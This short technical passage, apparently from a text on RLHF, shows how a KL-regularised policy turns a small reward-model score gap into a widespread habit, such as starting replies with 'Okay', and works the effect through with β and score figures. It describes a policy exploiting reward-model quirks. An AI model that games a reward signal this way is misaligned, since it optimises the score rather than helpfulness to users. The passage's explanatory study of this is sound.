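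Some of these habits are not ranking errors in any single response. Baldo and colleagues point out that starting a reply with "Okay" is harmless unless most replies do it. How common such a habit becomes depends partly on the size of the score gap. Suppose two replies are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, but the one that starts with "Okay" scores 0.2 higher. With β at 0.1, the best policy writes that reply 7.4 times as often as the other. A flatter loss that halved the gap would reduce this to 2.7 times, and so would doubling β.
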